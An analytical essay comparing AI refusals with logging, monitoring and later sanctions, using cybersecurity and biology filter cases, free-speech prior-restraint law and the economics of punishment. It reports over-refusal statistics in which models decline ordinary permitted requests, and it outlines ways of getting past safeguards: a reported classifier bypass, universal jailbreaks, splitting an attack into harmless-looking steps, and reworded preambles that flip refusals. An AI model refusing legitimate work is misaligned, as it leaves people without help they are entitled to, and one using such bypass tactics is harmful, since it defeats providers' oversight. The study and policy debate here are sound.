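# Logging, monitoring and after-the-fact liability as alternatives to AI refusal

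## What refusal does, and what would replace it

In AI safety, refusal means that a language model declines to give some or all of the help a user asks for. It is the most familiar safeguard against the misuse of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests (prompts) with text or code and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. The provider, the company that runs the model and offers access to it, decides what the model should refuse to supply, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or a working program for breaking into a stranger's computer. As long as the refusal holds, the user can't get the refused help from that model.

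A provider could instead answer more of these requests and deal with misuse afterwards. It would keep records of what people asked and what the model answered, search them for signs of harmful projects, and then close accounts, inform the police or sue. Most tools are sold on similar terms. A hardware shop, for example, sells crowbars to anyone who pays and leaves burglary to the police. This approach gives honest users their answers, but it also gives dishonest users theirs, so preventing harm depends on what happens after the model answers. Most AI companies now combine refusal with after-the-fact measures, and the dispute is over how much each can achieve.

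### One request, two senders

The dispute is sharpest over dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shares a private codebase with a model and asks it to look for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common security flaws in web software. The same request, with the same correct answer, could come from a programmer who maintains the code and wants to fix it or from a thief who has obtained a copy and wants to find a way in.

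Refusal acts before the user sees an answer. The provider can block the request before the model processes it, or block the answer after the model writes it. Either way, both the thief and the programmer have to look for flaws by some other means.

Suppose the provider answers instead. The programmer's next request is probably for a repair. The thief still has to write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to get in), find computers that run the vulnerable software, and break into one. If he keeps using the model for these steps, his requests stop resembling the programmer's, and a provider that examines its records can close his account or warn the software's owner before any damage occurs. This interception is possible only while he is still preparing. After the break-in, he can still be caught and punished, and the victim compensated. That is too late to prevent this theft, but the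 prospect of it may deter the next thief.

The provider's chance of intercepting the thief depends on how he works. He may take the list of flaws and finish the job with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider seeing how it is used. The first provider's records then contain only one request, which looks like routine maintenance. Or he may ask for everything at once. Another example from Linder and colleagues is a request to scan the code, write exploits for any flaws found, search the internet for targets and attack them. If a model can do all that unaided, preparation lasts only as long as the model takes to do it, and the provider must notice within that time to intercept the attack.

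### How a refusal comes about

Some refusals come from the model's training. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes two steps. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model example prompts with ideal responses, some of which decline the request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers (or other models) rank pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the model shifts towards the kind they ranked higher. The model learns a tendency to refuse certain prompts, with no written rule that anyone could look up, and rewording a prompt can change the outcome. One user told El Touny that ChatGPT had declined a question about the US government's AI Action Plan, citing safety, and then answered it when it was reworded.

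Other refusals come from a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests or answers into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, is a well-documented case. In April, Anthropic had kept an earlier model of the same class from the public because of its skill at hacking. According to the launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers screen for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flags an exchange, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer and the user gets a notice. With this arrangement, according to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. The programmer with code to check would still have got help, but from the weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark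 Problems* reports that some flagged prompts were refused outright. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch of model in a separate log, so outside testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had been testing.

Anthropic at first hid one of these safeguards from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company changed course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests. In an apology quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because it has to withstand users' probing, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent people. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and promised visibility. An open refusal still shows an attacker where the boundary lies, and he can then rephrase his request, which gives a provider reason to draw the boundary wide.

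The other reason for wide boundaries is that neither the model nor the classifier can normally tell from a prompt who sent it, who they work for or why they are asking, unless the provider has checked the user's identity and work beforehand (verified access). Linder and colleagues showed that a stated purpose is a poor substitute for such checks. They wrote a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", copy them, and wipe the activity logs, then gave it two different preambles. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other, though the actions were identical. One pair of prompts can't show how often this happens, but it does show that relying on what people say about themselves benefits those who lie well.

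In biology, beneficial and harmful work can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

### Refusing the wrong requests

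Over-refusal means refusing a request that was legitimate and safe to answer. Early tests measured it with prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about popular methods of shoplifting. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites OR-Bench, a large test of this kind. Across the 32 models compared, safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order on both. This is the pattern we would expect if developers made models safer mostly by lowering the threshold for refusal, and only a little by making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones.

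Pattison and colleagues looked for a different mistake. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and a model ought to decline. In the others, something was plainly wrong: the authority had no standing, the rule was indefensible, its application was unfair, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including national governments and landlords, and an automated check removed any case where a reasonable person could have defended the rule. They sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including the Claude, GPT and Gemini versions of spring 2026. Another model sorted the responses into helping, deflecting and flatly refusing. Two human reviewers checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them.

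The models helped in 24.6 per cent of 19,430 responses to requests about bad rules. Some of those requests called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as cybersecurity knowledge, and refusing them may well have been right. But the models also failed to help with 59.6 per cent of the requests that involved no such knowledge. The GPT-5.4 models helped with 8 to 11 per cent of requests about bad rules. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules.

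The 59.6 per cent figure counts deflections, in which the model offered sympathy, general information or a legal route, as well as outright refusals. Every request was for help with evasion rather than with writing a complaint, and the cases were synthetic. Even so, a fear of spreading dangerous knowledge cannot explain refusals of requests that involved none. Such refusals add little safety, and a provider could drop many of them without replacing them with a system of records and sanctions.

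Fable 5's biology filter is a harder case, because the provider over-refused on purpose. In June 2026 The Verge tried the model on school-level questions. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026), Fable 5 would not discuss cell membranes, mitochondria, hay fever, asthma drugs, antibiotic resistance or how mRNA vaccines work, though in many cases Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 did answer The Verge's questions about cancer, and it explained TNT and the use of chlorine as a chemical weapon. But Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a reporter who asked how cancer misinformation spreads online was immediately switched to another model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off the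 filter but got a normal answer shortly afterwards. In July, when the model came back from a suspension forced by the US government, users were still posting screenshots of blocked questions, including one about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026).

Reporters pick questions like these because the refusals look silly, but a dozen examples don't show how often the model refuses. Anthropic wrote in August that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months and because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign, which was very large at launch.

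Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but that average includes everyone who used the model to write business software or edit a letter. The share must have been far higher for biologists. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with more detailed exceptions for benign uses, retrained it, and measured about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks. It published no matching figure for how many harmful requests the new version misses, saying only that the classifier still generally triggers on them. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so by Anthropic's own account Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. The loss is serious for these researchers, but not for a pupil who asks about mitochondria and gets a perfectly good answer from the weaker model.

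### Judging content instead of topic

Blocking by topic treats a question about cell membranes and a question about enhancing a virus as the same sort of thing. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose to judge a cybersecurity request by what the answer would technically accomplish, and to ignore both its topic and the user's account of himself. They had experts label a collection of prompts and refined the categories wherever two similar prompts seemed to deserve different treatment. Five properties survived:

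- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the answer would carry out.
- Offensive risk: how likely and how severe the harm would be if the user meant harm.
- Technical complexity: how much expertise the answer supplies.
- Defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve a system's security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users: how often defenders ask for such a thing in ordinary work.

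The model's contribution to an attack grows as the code-scanning request changes. Scanning for syntax errors contributes nothing, while scanning for security flaws contributes a little, because the attacker still has most of the work to do. If the model also writes an exploit for each flaw, it does the main technical work, and if it then finds targets and attacks them, it does nearly all the work.

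Linder and colleagues estimate harm for a single answer, by how much it raises the chance that an attack succeeds and how bad the attack would be, but they estimate benefit across everyone who asks. They do this because defensive value accumulates over a large population, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, which criticises Fable 5's filters, argues that models like Fable 5 favour defence on balance because defenders vastly outnumber attackers and repair software at scale. It cites an open letter in which more than a hundred security executives called the blocked behaviour routine defensive work. Defenders surely do outnumber attackers, but that does not settle whether the models favour defence if most of the harm comes from a few very capable attackers. A provider would also need to know how much those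 few gain from the model. Under Linder and colleagues' framework, each provider sets the threshold according to its own tolerance for risk.

Anthropic has since moved in this direction. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, may look for software vulnerabilities but may not write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of a 60 per cent fall in cybersecurity false positives to this change. Both the programmer and the thief can now get a list of flaws from the strongest public Claude model, so any remaining protection at that step has to come from watching what the thief does next.

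Linder and colleagues acknowledge that a request's content is a limited guide. An attacker can split a project into many small requests, each of which contributes almost nothing. They cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a real case of such requests adding up to a dangerous capability. They conclude that judging prompts one at a time is necessary but insufficient. Someone also has to review the whole sequence, which requires a record of it.

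### The parts of the after-the-fact approach

Fable 5 had such a record from the start. When Anthropic announced its classifiers, it also said it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find and reduce false positives. The records therefore help correct the refusals, which in turn give the company time to use the records. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on all kinds of requests) is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

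A provider that wanted to refuse much less would have to rely more on what it does after answering. It would have to record prompts, answers and account details, and keep them long enough to reveal a project carried out slowly. It would have to detect the thief among the many programmers whose first request was the same as his. Detection leads only to an account, which may be no more than an email address and a stolen card, so the provider would also have to identify the person behind it. Otherwise it can only close the account, and he can open another, whereas the police and the courts can act against a named person. Even if he is identified, he may be abroad or penniless, and the victim will then seek compensation from the company whose model found the flaw.

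## Prior restraint in free-speech law, and how far it resembles an AI refusal

A prior restraint is a legal order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. Subsequent punishment is a penalty for speech after publication, such as damages for libel. American courts strongly prefer subsequent punishment, even for falsehoods. Some critics of AI refusals apply the same preference to language models. They argue that a model should answer, and that any action should come later, against people who misuse the answer. The analogy holds only to the extent that the courts' reasons also apply to a model's refusal.

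### How the law came to prefer punishment afterwards

English printers once needed a licenser's approval before they could print. In his influential *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, William Blackstone defended the system that replaced licensing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel* reprints the passage in which he wrote that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". Anyone may publish what he likes, but if it is illegal he "must take the consequence of his own temerity". Blackstone objected that licensing let one man's prejudices decide every disputed question in learning, religion and government, whereas a court would judge a particular text after a fair trial. He also thought that if nobody could abuse the press without a suitable punishment, deterrence would remove the need for an inspector, who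 would spoil its good uses as well.

Press freedom as Blackstone described it was narrow. In a criminal prosecution for libel, truth was no defence, and even an abusive private letter counted as publication. According to Reason's *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech*, the historian Wendell Bird found that most people at the time already believed in a right to criticise the government without going to jail, and that Blackstone passed off a contested view as settled law. The jurist Thomas Cooley later objected that press liberty would be a mockery if the authorities could punish harmless publications that they could not stop. The same objection applies to an AI provider that answers every question and then closes the accounts of people who asked odd ones. The provider would meet Blackstone's standard, but its users would be little better off.

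The US Supreme Court quoted Blackstone and Cooley in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), its leading case on prior restraint. In nine issues in the autumn of 1927, *The Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis newspaper, accused the police chief and other officials of letting a Jewish gangster run the city's gambling and bootlegging. A state law let a judge close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance, unless the publisher could prove that the charges were true and printed with good motives. A publisher who started up again faced up to a year in jail for contempt of court.

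Minnesota's highest court had defended the law by arguing that libel prosecutions don't work very well, since people whom a newspaper attacks seldom go to court. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called the arrangement "the essence of censorship" and held that punishment afterwards was the appropriate remedy for abuses. He quoted James Madison's view that it is better to leave the press a few "noxious branches" than to injure the healthy ones by pruning. The Court thus knew that later punishment would miss some offenders and accepted the harm they would do, which is harder to justify when that harm could be an epidemic rather than a damaged reputation.

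In the opinion, reprinted in Princeton University's *Prior Restraint of Expression*, Hughes allowed exceptions for obstruction of military recruiting, the sailing dates of troop ships, the number and location of troops, obscenity, and incitement to violence or to the overthrow of the government. None of them applied to *The Saturday Press*, but lawyers have used them ever since. vLex's *Near v. Minnesota* describes the case as both the classic precedent against prior restraints and the starting point for most defences of them.

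In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court gave several reasons to expect a censor to block too much. Maryland's courts had convicted a Baltimore cinema owner of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, even though the state conceded that the board would have licensed it. Justice William Brennan wrote for the Court that "the censor's business is to censor", so a censor is likely to care less about free expression than an independent court would. A prosecutor has to start a case and prove it, whereas Maryland's scheme required the exhibitor to go to court and persuade a judge that his film deserved protection. In the one case whose timing was on record, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. Few exhibitors would fight that long over a single film, so the censor's mistakes would usually stand.

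Brennan cited a 1955 article by Thomas Emerson, *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, as support for the censor's bias, and added that Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because exhibitors with poor cases probably didn't appeal. The Court still allowed film licensing, but required the censor to bear the burden of proof, to license the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and to leave the final decision to a judge, who must reach it promptly. Two justices would have abolished all film censorship, however quick the process.

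Brennan's reasons concern procedure more than timing, which is a reason to doubt that the line between "before" and "after" deserves so much weight. Justice Pierce Butler, dissenting in *Near*, argued that the Minnesota law was not a prior restraint, because no official inspected the newspaper in advance and a judge acted only after reading published issues. In *Freedman*, Brennan recommended a New York procedure under which a judge could stop the sale of an obscene book, but only after a quick hearing with both sides present. The threat of a later penalty can also silence people beforehand. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because a seller who must answer for every book on his shelves will stock fewer books. If the objection to censorship is that a biased official decides alone and nobody can overrule him, then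 a refusal could be better than a later punishment if it is decided with more care.

### Where a refusal resembles a censor's ban

SpeechMap, a project that tests what models will and won't help people say, calls filters like those on Claude Fable 5 "algorithmic prior restraint". (Its author drafted the argument with Claude's help.) The phrase adapts the legal scholar Jack Balkin's "digital prior restraint", which describes governments pressing private platforms to block what people have written. SpeechMap argues that a model's refusal comes even earlier, because an essay the model won't help with may never be written, while a post that a platform blocks at least existed as a draft.

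This makes the loss hard to judge, since nobody can read the unwritten essays. But the request still exists, so anyone can send it again, publish the result or try it on another model. Journalists learned this way that Fable 5 would not explain mitochondria. SpeechMap concedes that model refusals are easier to monitor in this respect than social media moderation.

The *Freedman* safeguards give a more exact test, and an ordinary refusal meets none of them. The classifier blocks the request, and the user must then reword it or complain. The provider has no deadline for correcting a mistake, and no independent body reviews one. According to SpeechMap, consumer users of Fable 5 saw a vague notice that didn't explain what had triggered the filter or why, though developers using the API got better information. A lawsuit would make no sense for most users, since the exhibitor's stake in one film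 was already too small to justify one, and a single chatbot answer is worth far less.

Like government censors, AI providers have an incentive to block too much. People will blame a provider for an attack that its model assisted, but will rarely hear about a student who didn't get an answer. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch. But providers also have a reason to loosen their restrictions that the Maryland censors lacked, because frustrated customers can switch to a competitor. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter within about two months, without a court order.

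### Where the comparison fails

The US Constitution's free-speech protections restrain the government, not private companies, so Anthropic may decline to have its model write about viruses. The Constitution may even protect that refusal. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that a company that selects training data and shapes a model's guardrails makes editorial choices, as a newspaper editor does. If he is right, a law that forced providers to answer more would itself raise a free-speech problem. Since prior-restraint doctrine gives users no right to an answer, the case for answering more has to rest on the reasons behind the doctrine.

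A refused user can also look elsewhere, or write the essay himself. SpeechMap replies that licensing didn't stop anyone from speaking in the town square either. It controlled the printing press, which produced speech at scale, and more and more people now write with the help of a model. On this view, a refusal makes it harder to write about certain topics, and how much harder depends on whether other providers refuse the same things. If they don't, honest users and attackers lose only a few minutes, and the refusal prevents very little. If they all do, the refusal does the most for safety because it may stop an attacker, but it also most resembles censorship because the honest user has no other model to turn to.

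The kind of text also differs. *The Saturday Press* printed accusations that readers could believe or reject, whereas a working exploit gives an attacker access to a computer whatever anyone believes. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, calls it a difficult and unresolved question whether the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, protects accurate information that criminals can use, such as how to build a bomb or pick a lock. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points to its 1990s lawsuits against export controls on encryption software, which helped to establish that code is speech. Those cases concerned programmers who wanted to share their work with the public. An attack program that a model writes for one customer adds nothing to public debate if nobody else sees it, though a lecture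 on how such programs work might.

For after-the-fact liability, the most important difference between a newspaper and an AI model is that the newspaper publishes openly. The police chief of Minneapolis could read what *The Saturday Press* printed about him, and he knew whom to sue. A model's answer goes to one person in private, perhaps under a false name, and the eventual victim doesn't know anyone asked. Blackstone could recommend punishing publishers afterwards, without an inspector, because the offence was public. A provider that wants to punish misuse has to do the inspecting itself, by keeping records of what everybody asks and searching them, which may make people afraid to ask.

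### Whether a model's answer counts as speech

If officials required AI refusals by law, free-speech law would restrict the government, even if it did not restrict the company. The strength of that restriction would depend on whether a model's answer is speech and, if so, whose speech it is.

Volokh argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output, for three reasons. Companies shape their models' output through training and safeguards, somewhat as a publisher shapes a newspaper. Users have a right to receive information, which he thinks is the strongest reason. Many users also turn the output into their own speech, using the model as a film-maker uses a camera. The usual exceptions would still apply. For instance, a false and damaging statement about a real person could be libel even if a model composed it.

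Barthold relies mainly on the right to receive information, citing cases such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. He reasons that if Americans may receive *Peking Review* without having to request it, they may receive answers from a language model. He adds that the government could not evade this right by regulating the models at the source, because under *Smith* a burden on the bookseller is also a burden on the reader.

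Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that no one with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers. The developers aren't speaking, because they built a system to say almost anything, cannot predict what it will say, and would reject many of the opinions it produces. Salib compares them to parents, who are not the speakers of what their child says. The user isn't speaking either, because he asked in order to hear something he hadn't thought of. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company has no speech rights in the output.

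The two sides are closer than Salib's title suggests. He accepts that people have an interest in listening to a model and in using it as a tool for their own speech, and that the First Amendment gives these activities some protection. The disagreement is over how much. If an answer is fully protected speech, a law that requires models to refuse certain content would have to pass the most demanding constitutional tests, and Salib fears that the laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe would fail them. If the law merely burdens listening or the use of a tool, courts would apply more lenient tests. *Lamont* seems to me a problem for him, because *Peking Review* was written by foreigners abroad with no First Amendment rights, readers only had to return a postcard to receive it, and the government still lost. But the case was about political ideas, so it does little to settle whether there is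 an equally strong right to receive a list of the flaws in someone else's software.

Courts have hardly begun to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her son's suicide. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She declined, writing that it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Barthold thinks the ruling is plainly wrong. The parties later settled, so no appeals court will rule on the case.

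### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The events of June 2026 come much closer to prior restraint than an ordinary refusal does, because the government took part. That spring, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, its restricted model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic complied, though it was unclear whether the White House had any legal power to insist. On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary review of new models before release.

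Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. According to SpeechMap, researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass its cybersecurity classifier. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, unless Anthropic obtained a licence. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

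The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was shaky. The Commerce Department sent a letter under its power to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. The rule it cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain what the military use was. Commerce also had to treat access to a model as an export. American law counts the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only an answer, not the model's source code or weights (the learned numbers that make it work). In 2016 the department had explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing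 as a service outside these rules.

Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can use distillation, collecting enough of the model's answers to train a copy. The essay counters that compiled software is exempt from this kind of export control even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on similar grounds and also argued that the model and its outputs are informational material, which a related sanctions law exempts from control.

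Nobody outside Commerce and Anthropic knows what they then agreed. They negotiated in private for almost three weeks while the department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity requests, including some routine coding. The Commerce Secretary announced that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. It objected that such a process should not become the long-term default.

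The directive falls well short of the *Freedman* standard. The government gave no warning, held no hearing, set itself no deadline and did not go to a judge. The directive could also cut off every use of the model, from security research to personal letters, whereas a film board considered one film at a time. In the directive's defence, Commerce objected to a capability, not an opinion. SpeechMap sees this as part of the problem, because the legal doctrines against government pressure on platforms assume that officials are targeting speech. EFF leaves open whether the directive was a misguided security measure or another attempt to punish Anthropic. It points out that the government imposed no export controls on rival models with similar hacking abilities, and that it had earlier punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans.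 Mowshowitz supports a formal review of the most powerful models before release, but objects to case-by-case decisions without clear rules, which favour well-connected companies.

SpeechMap goes further and claims that the cybersecurity filters are now in effect regulation, which Anthropic could not loosen even if it wanted to. That claim is too strong, because Fable 5.1 began to search code for vulnerabilities in September, so either Anthropic was free to loosen the filters or Commerce allowed it to. SpeechMap is more convincing about the biology filter. The government may have asked for nothing there, been content with what it found, or made demands that the existing filter already met, and an outsider could not tell which. SpeechMap's tests of the relaunched model found changes in only a small fraction of prompts.

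The episode also limits what a provider can decide for itself. A company that concluded it could safely refuse fewer requests and monitor use more closely would still have to convince officials who have shown they can take its product off the market within a day.

### A court order against one user

The after-the-fact approach also has a prior-restraint problem. Its most common sanction is closing a user's account, which punishes past misuse by blocking all their future requests.

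A California court faced the issue in April 2026, when a woman identified as Jane Doe, who was suing OpenAI, asked for an emergency order to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. She said he had used it to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, sent them to her family and colleagues, and threatened her life. By her account, OpenAI's safety systems had flagged and banned his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. The company upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed itself the next day and apologised to him. Police had arrested him in January on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A criminal court had found him unfit for trial and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release because the state had been slow to transfer him. Judge Harold Kahn ordered that his ChatGPT accounts stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May.

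In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, written partly from his research assistant's report of the hearing, Volokh describes OpenAI's objection to the order. The company cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social networks. OpenAI argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose also stops him from using it to find ordinary information. Volokh agreed that the order raised serious constitutional concerns, above all because the man who lost access was not a party to the case and had no chance to speak for himself. OpenAI could have closed the account on its own initiative without raising these concerns. Volokh allowed that an emergency order might be justified where a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously ill.

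Volokh also noticed how easily an outsider can misread a chat history. Doe's lawyers cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" among the man's violent plans. Volokh guessed from the exhibits that it was about the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women harms the foetus.

The order closely resembles the one in *Near*. There, too, a judge forbade someone to continue because of what he had already published, and the majority called this censorship even though it came after the offence. Butler's dissent would support the California judge, because the order restrains only a man whose past conduct gave the court cause. His view seems more persuasive here than in *Near*, since this case involves stalking a woman and *Near* involved a newspaper's criticism of a police chief. But the ban also covers the man's questions about his medication or his legal rights, while a refusal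 would have blocked only the reports and the threats. When a model can recognise a person's harmful requests, refusing them restricts him less than a ban does.

### When publication could cause a catastrophe

*Near*'s troop-ship exception allows prior restraint when punishment would come too late. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court showed how narrow that exception is. The government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam. In a three-paragraph opinion, the Court ruled against the government because it had not overcome the heavy presumption that any prior restraint is invalid. The justices also wrote separate opinions. Hugo Black thought courts should never block the publication of news. William Douglas noted that the papers were all history and contained nothing more recent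 than 1968.

Other justices described what might have changed their minds. Brennan would have required the government to prove that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something akin to endangering a troop ship at sea, as Sacramento State's *New York Times v. US* quotes him. Potter Stewart, in his concurring opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, believed some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". He and Byron White thought the government could still punish the theft of the papers.

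Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren did find the danger great enough. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren issued a temporary order against publication and then an injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind against a publication in American history, according to the encyclopedia article *U.S. v. The Progressive*. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", in which case the right to publish would be worthless. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear weapons, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* reports. And he could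 rely on a statute, which the government had lacked in 1971. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone conceives it.

Brennan and Warren would treat a dangerous AI answer differently. Under Brennan's test, the state could almost never stop one in advance, because hardly any single answer leads "inevitably" to a disaster. The user still has to obtain materials, do the work and choose to cause harm. Warren allowed restraint when the chance of harm was modest but the possible loss was enormous. His reasoning would cover a recipe for a nerve agent or instructions for making a virus more contagious. Like bomb designs, these do little for public debate, and no later penalty could undo their use. I think Warren's approach is the better guide for a provider's own decisions, since a company that waited for near-certainty would refuse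 almost nothing. It is a dangerous rule for governments, because officials can describe almost any secret as a possible catastrophe. Whether a company or a government applied it, Warren's approach would not justify withholding an explanation of mitochondria or a list of flaws in an online shop's software.

The injunction did not keep the information secret. Other publications printed it while the appeal was under way, the government dropped the case, and no higher court decided whether Warren had been right. He could restrain one magazine but not everyone else who had worked out the same physics. A provider is in the same position if its model refuses to give a recipe that an open-weight model will supply.

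## When punishment afterwards works better than prevention

Brennan and Warren disagreed about how much danger justifies stopping someone in advance. Economists who study the law compare the costs of preventing a dangerous act with the costs of allowing it and penalising people who do harm. The better choice depends on how often the state catches them, how much they can pay, who understands the danger, and what enforcement costs. The theory concerns governments, but a provider faces most of the same trade-offs when it decides whether to refuse a request or answer it and act later.

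### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, assumed that offenders weigh benefits and costs as everyone else does. A person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from using his time in some other way. Say the offence brings him Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad for him as losing a sum s. His expected utility, or average satisfaction across the possible outcomes, is then

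p × U(Y − s) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the satisfaction he gets from a given amount of money. If he is indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − p × s. The threat deters him only if p × s, the expected penalty, exceeds his gain.

If a fraud brings in $10,000 and the police solve one such case in ten, the penalty must exceed $100,000 to deter it. But a culprit who owns $20,000, including the proceeds, faces an expected fine of at most $2,000, which is less than he gains from the fraud.

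Catching more people is expensive, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. A state that halves the chance of conviction and doubles the fine keeps the expected penalty the same and saves on police. Becker wrote society's total loss from crime as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × s × O,

where O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term the cost of punishing them. The factor b is about zero for a fine, which only moves money from one person to another, and above 1 for prison, which also needs guards and buildings. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the loss is smallest when the state convicts almost nobody and punishes those few very heavily.

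Judges commonly believe that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a proportionally higher penalty, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States mostly agreed. In Becker's model, this happens only if offenders enjoy risk, and then rare but harsh punishment is no longer the cheapest policy. Later research by Michael Mueller-Smith found that long prison sentences often turn prisoners into career criminals, according to the University of Michigan's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015). That finding is about people already in prison, so it doesn't show that the threat of a long sentence fails to deter others.

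A provider acting alone can impose a far smaller penalty than the courts can. If a banned user can replace his account for $20 and an hour's work, he loses only about that much, so even a certain ban can't deter a $10,000 fraud. A ban may still interrupt the fraud halfway, but punishment afterwards needs the police and the courts to deter anyone with much to gain.

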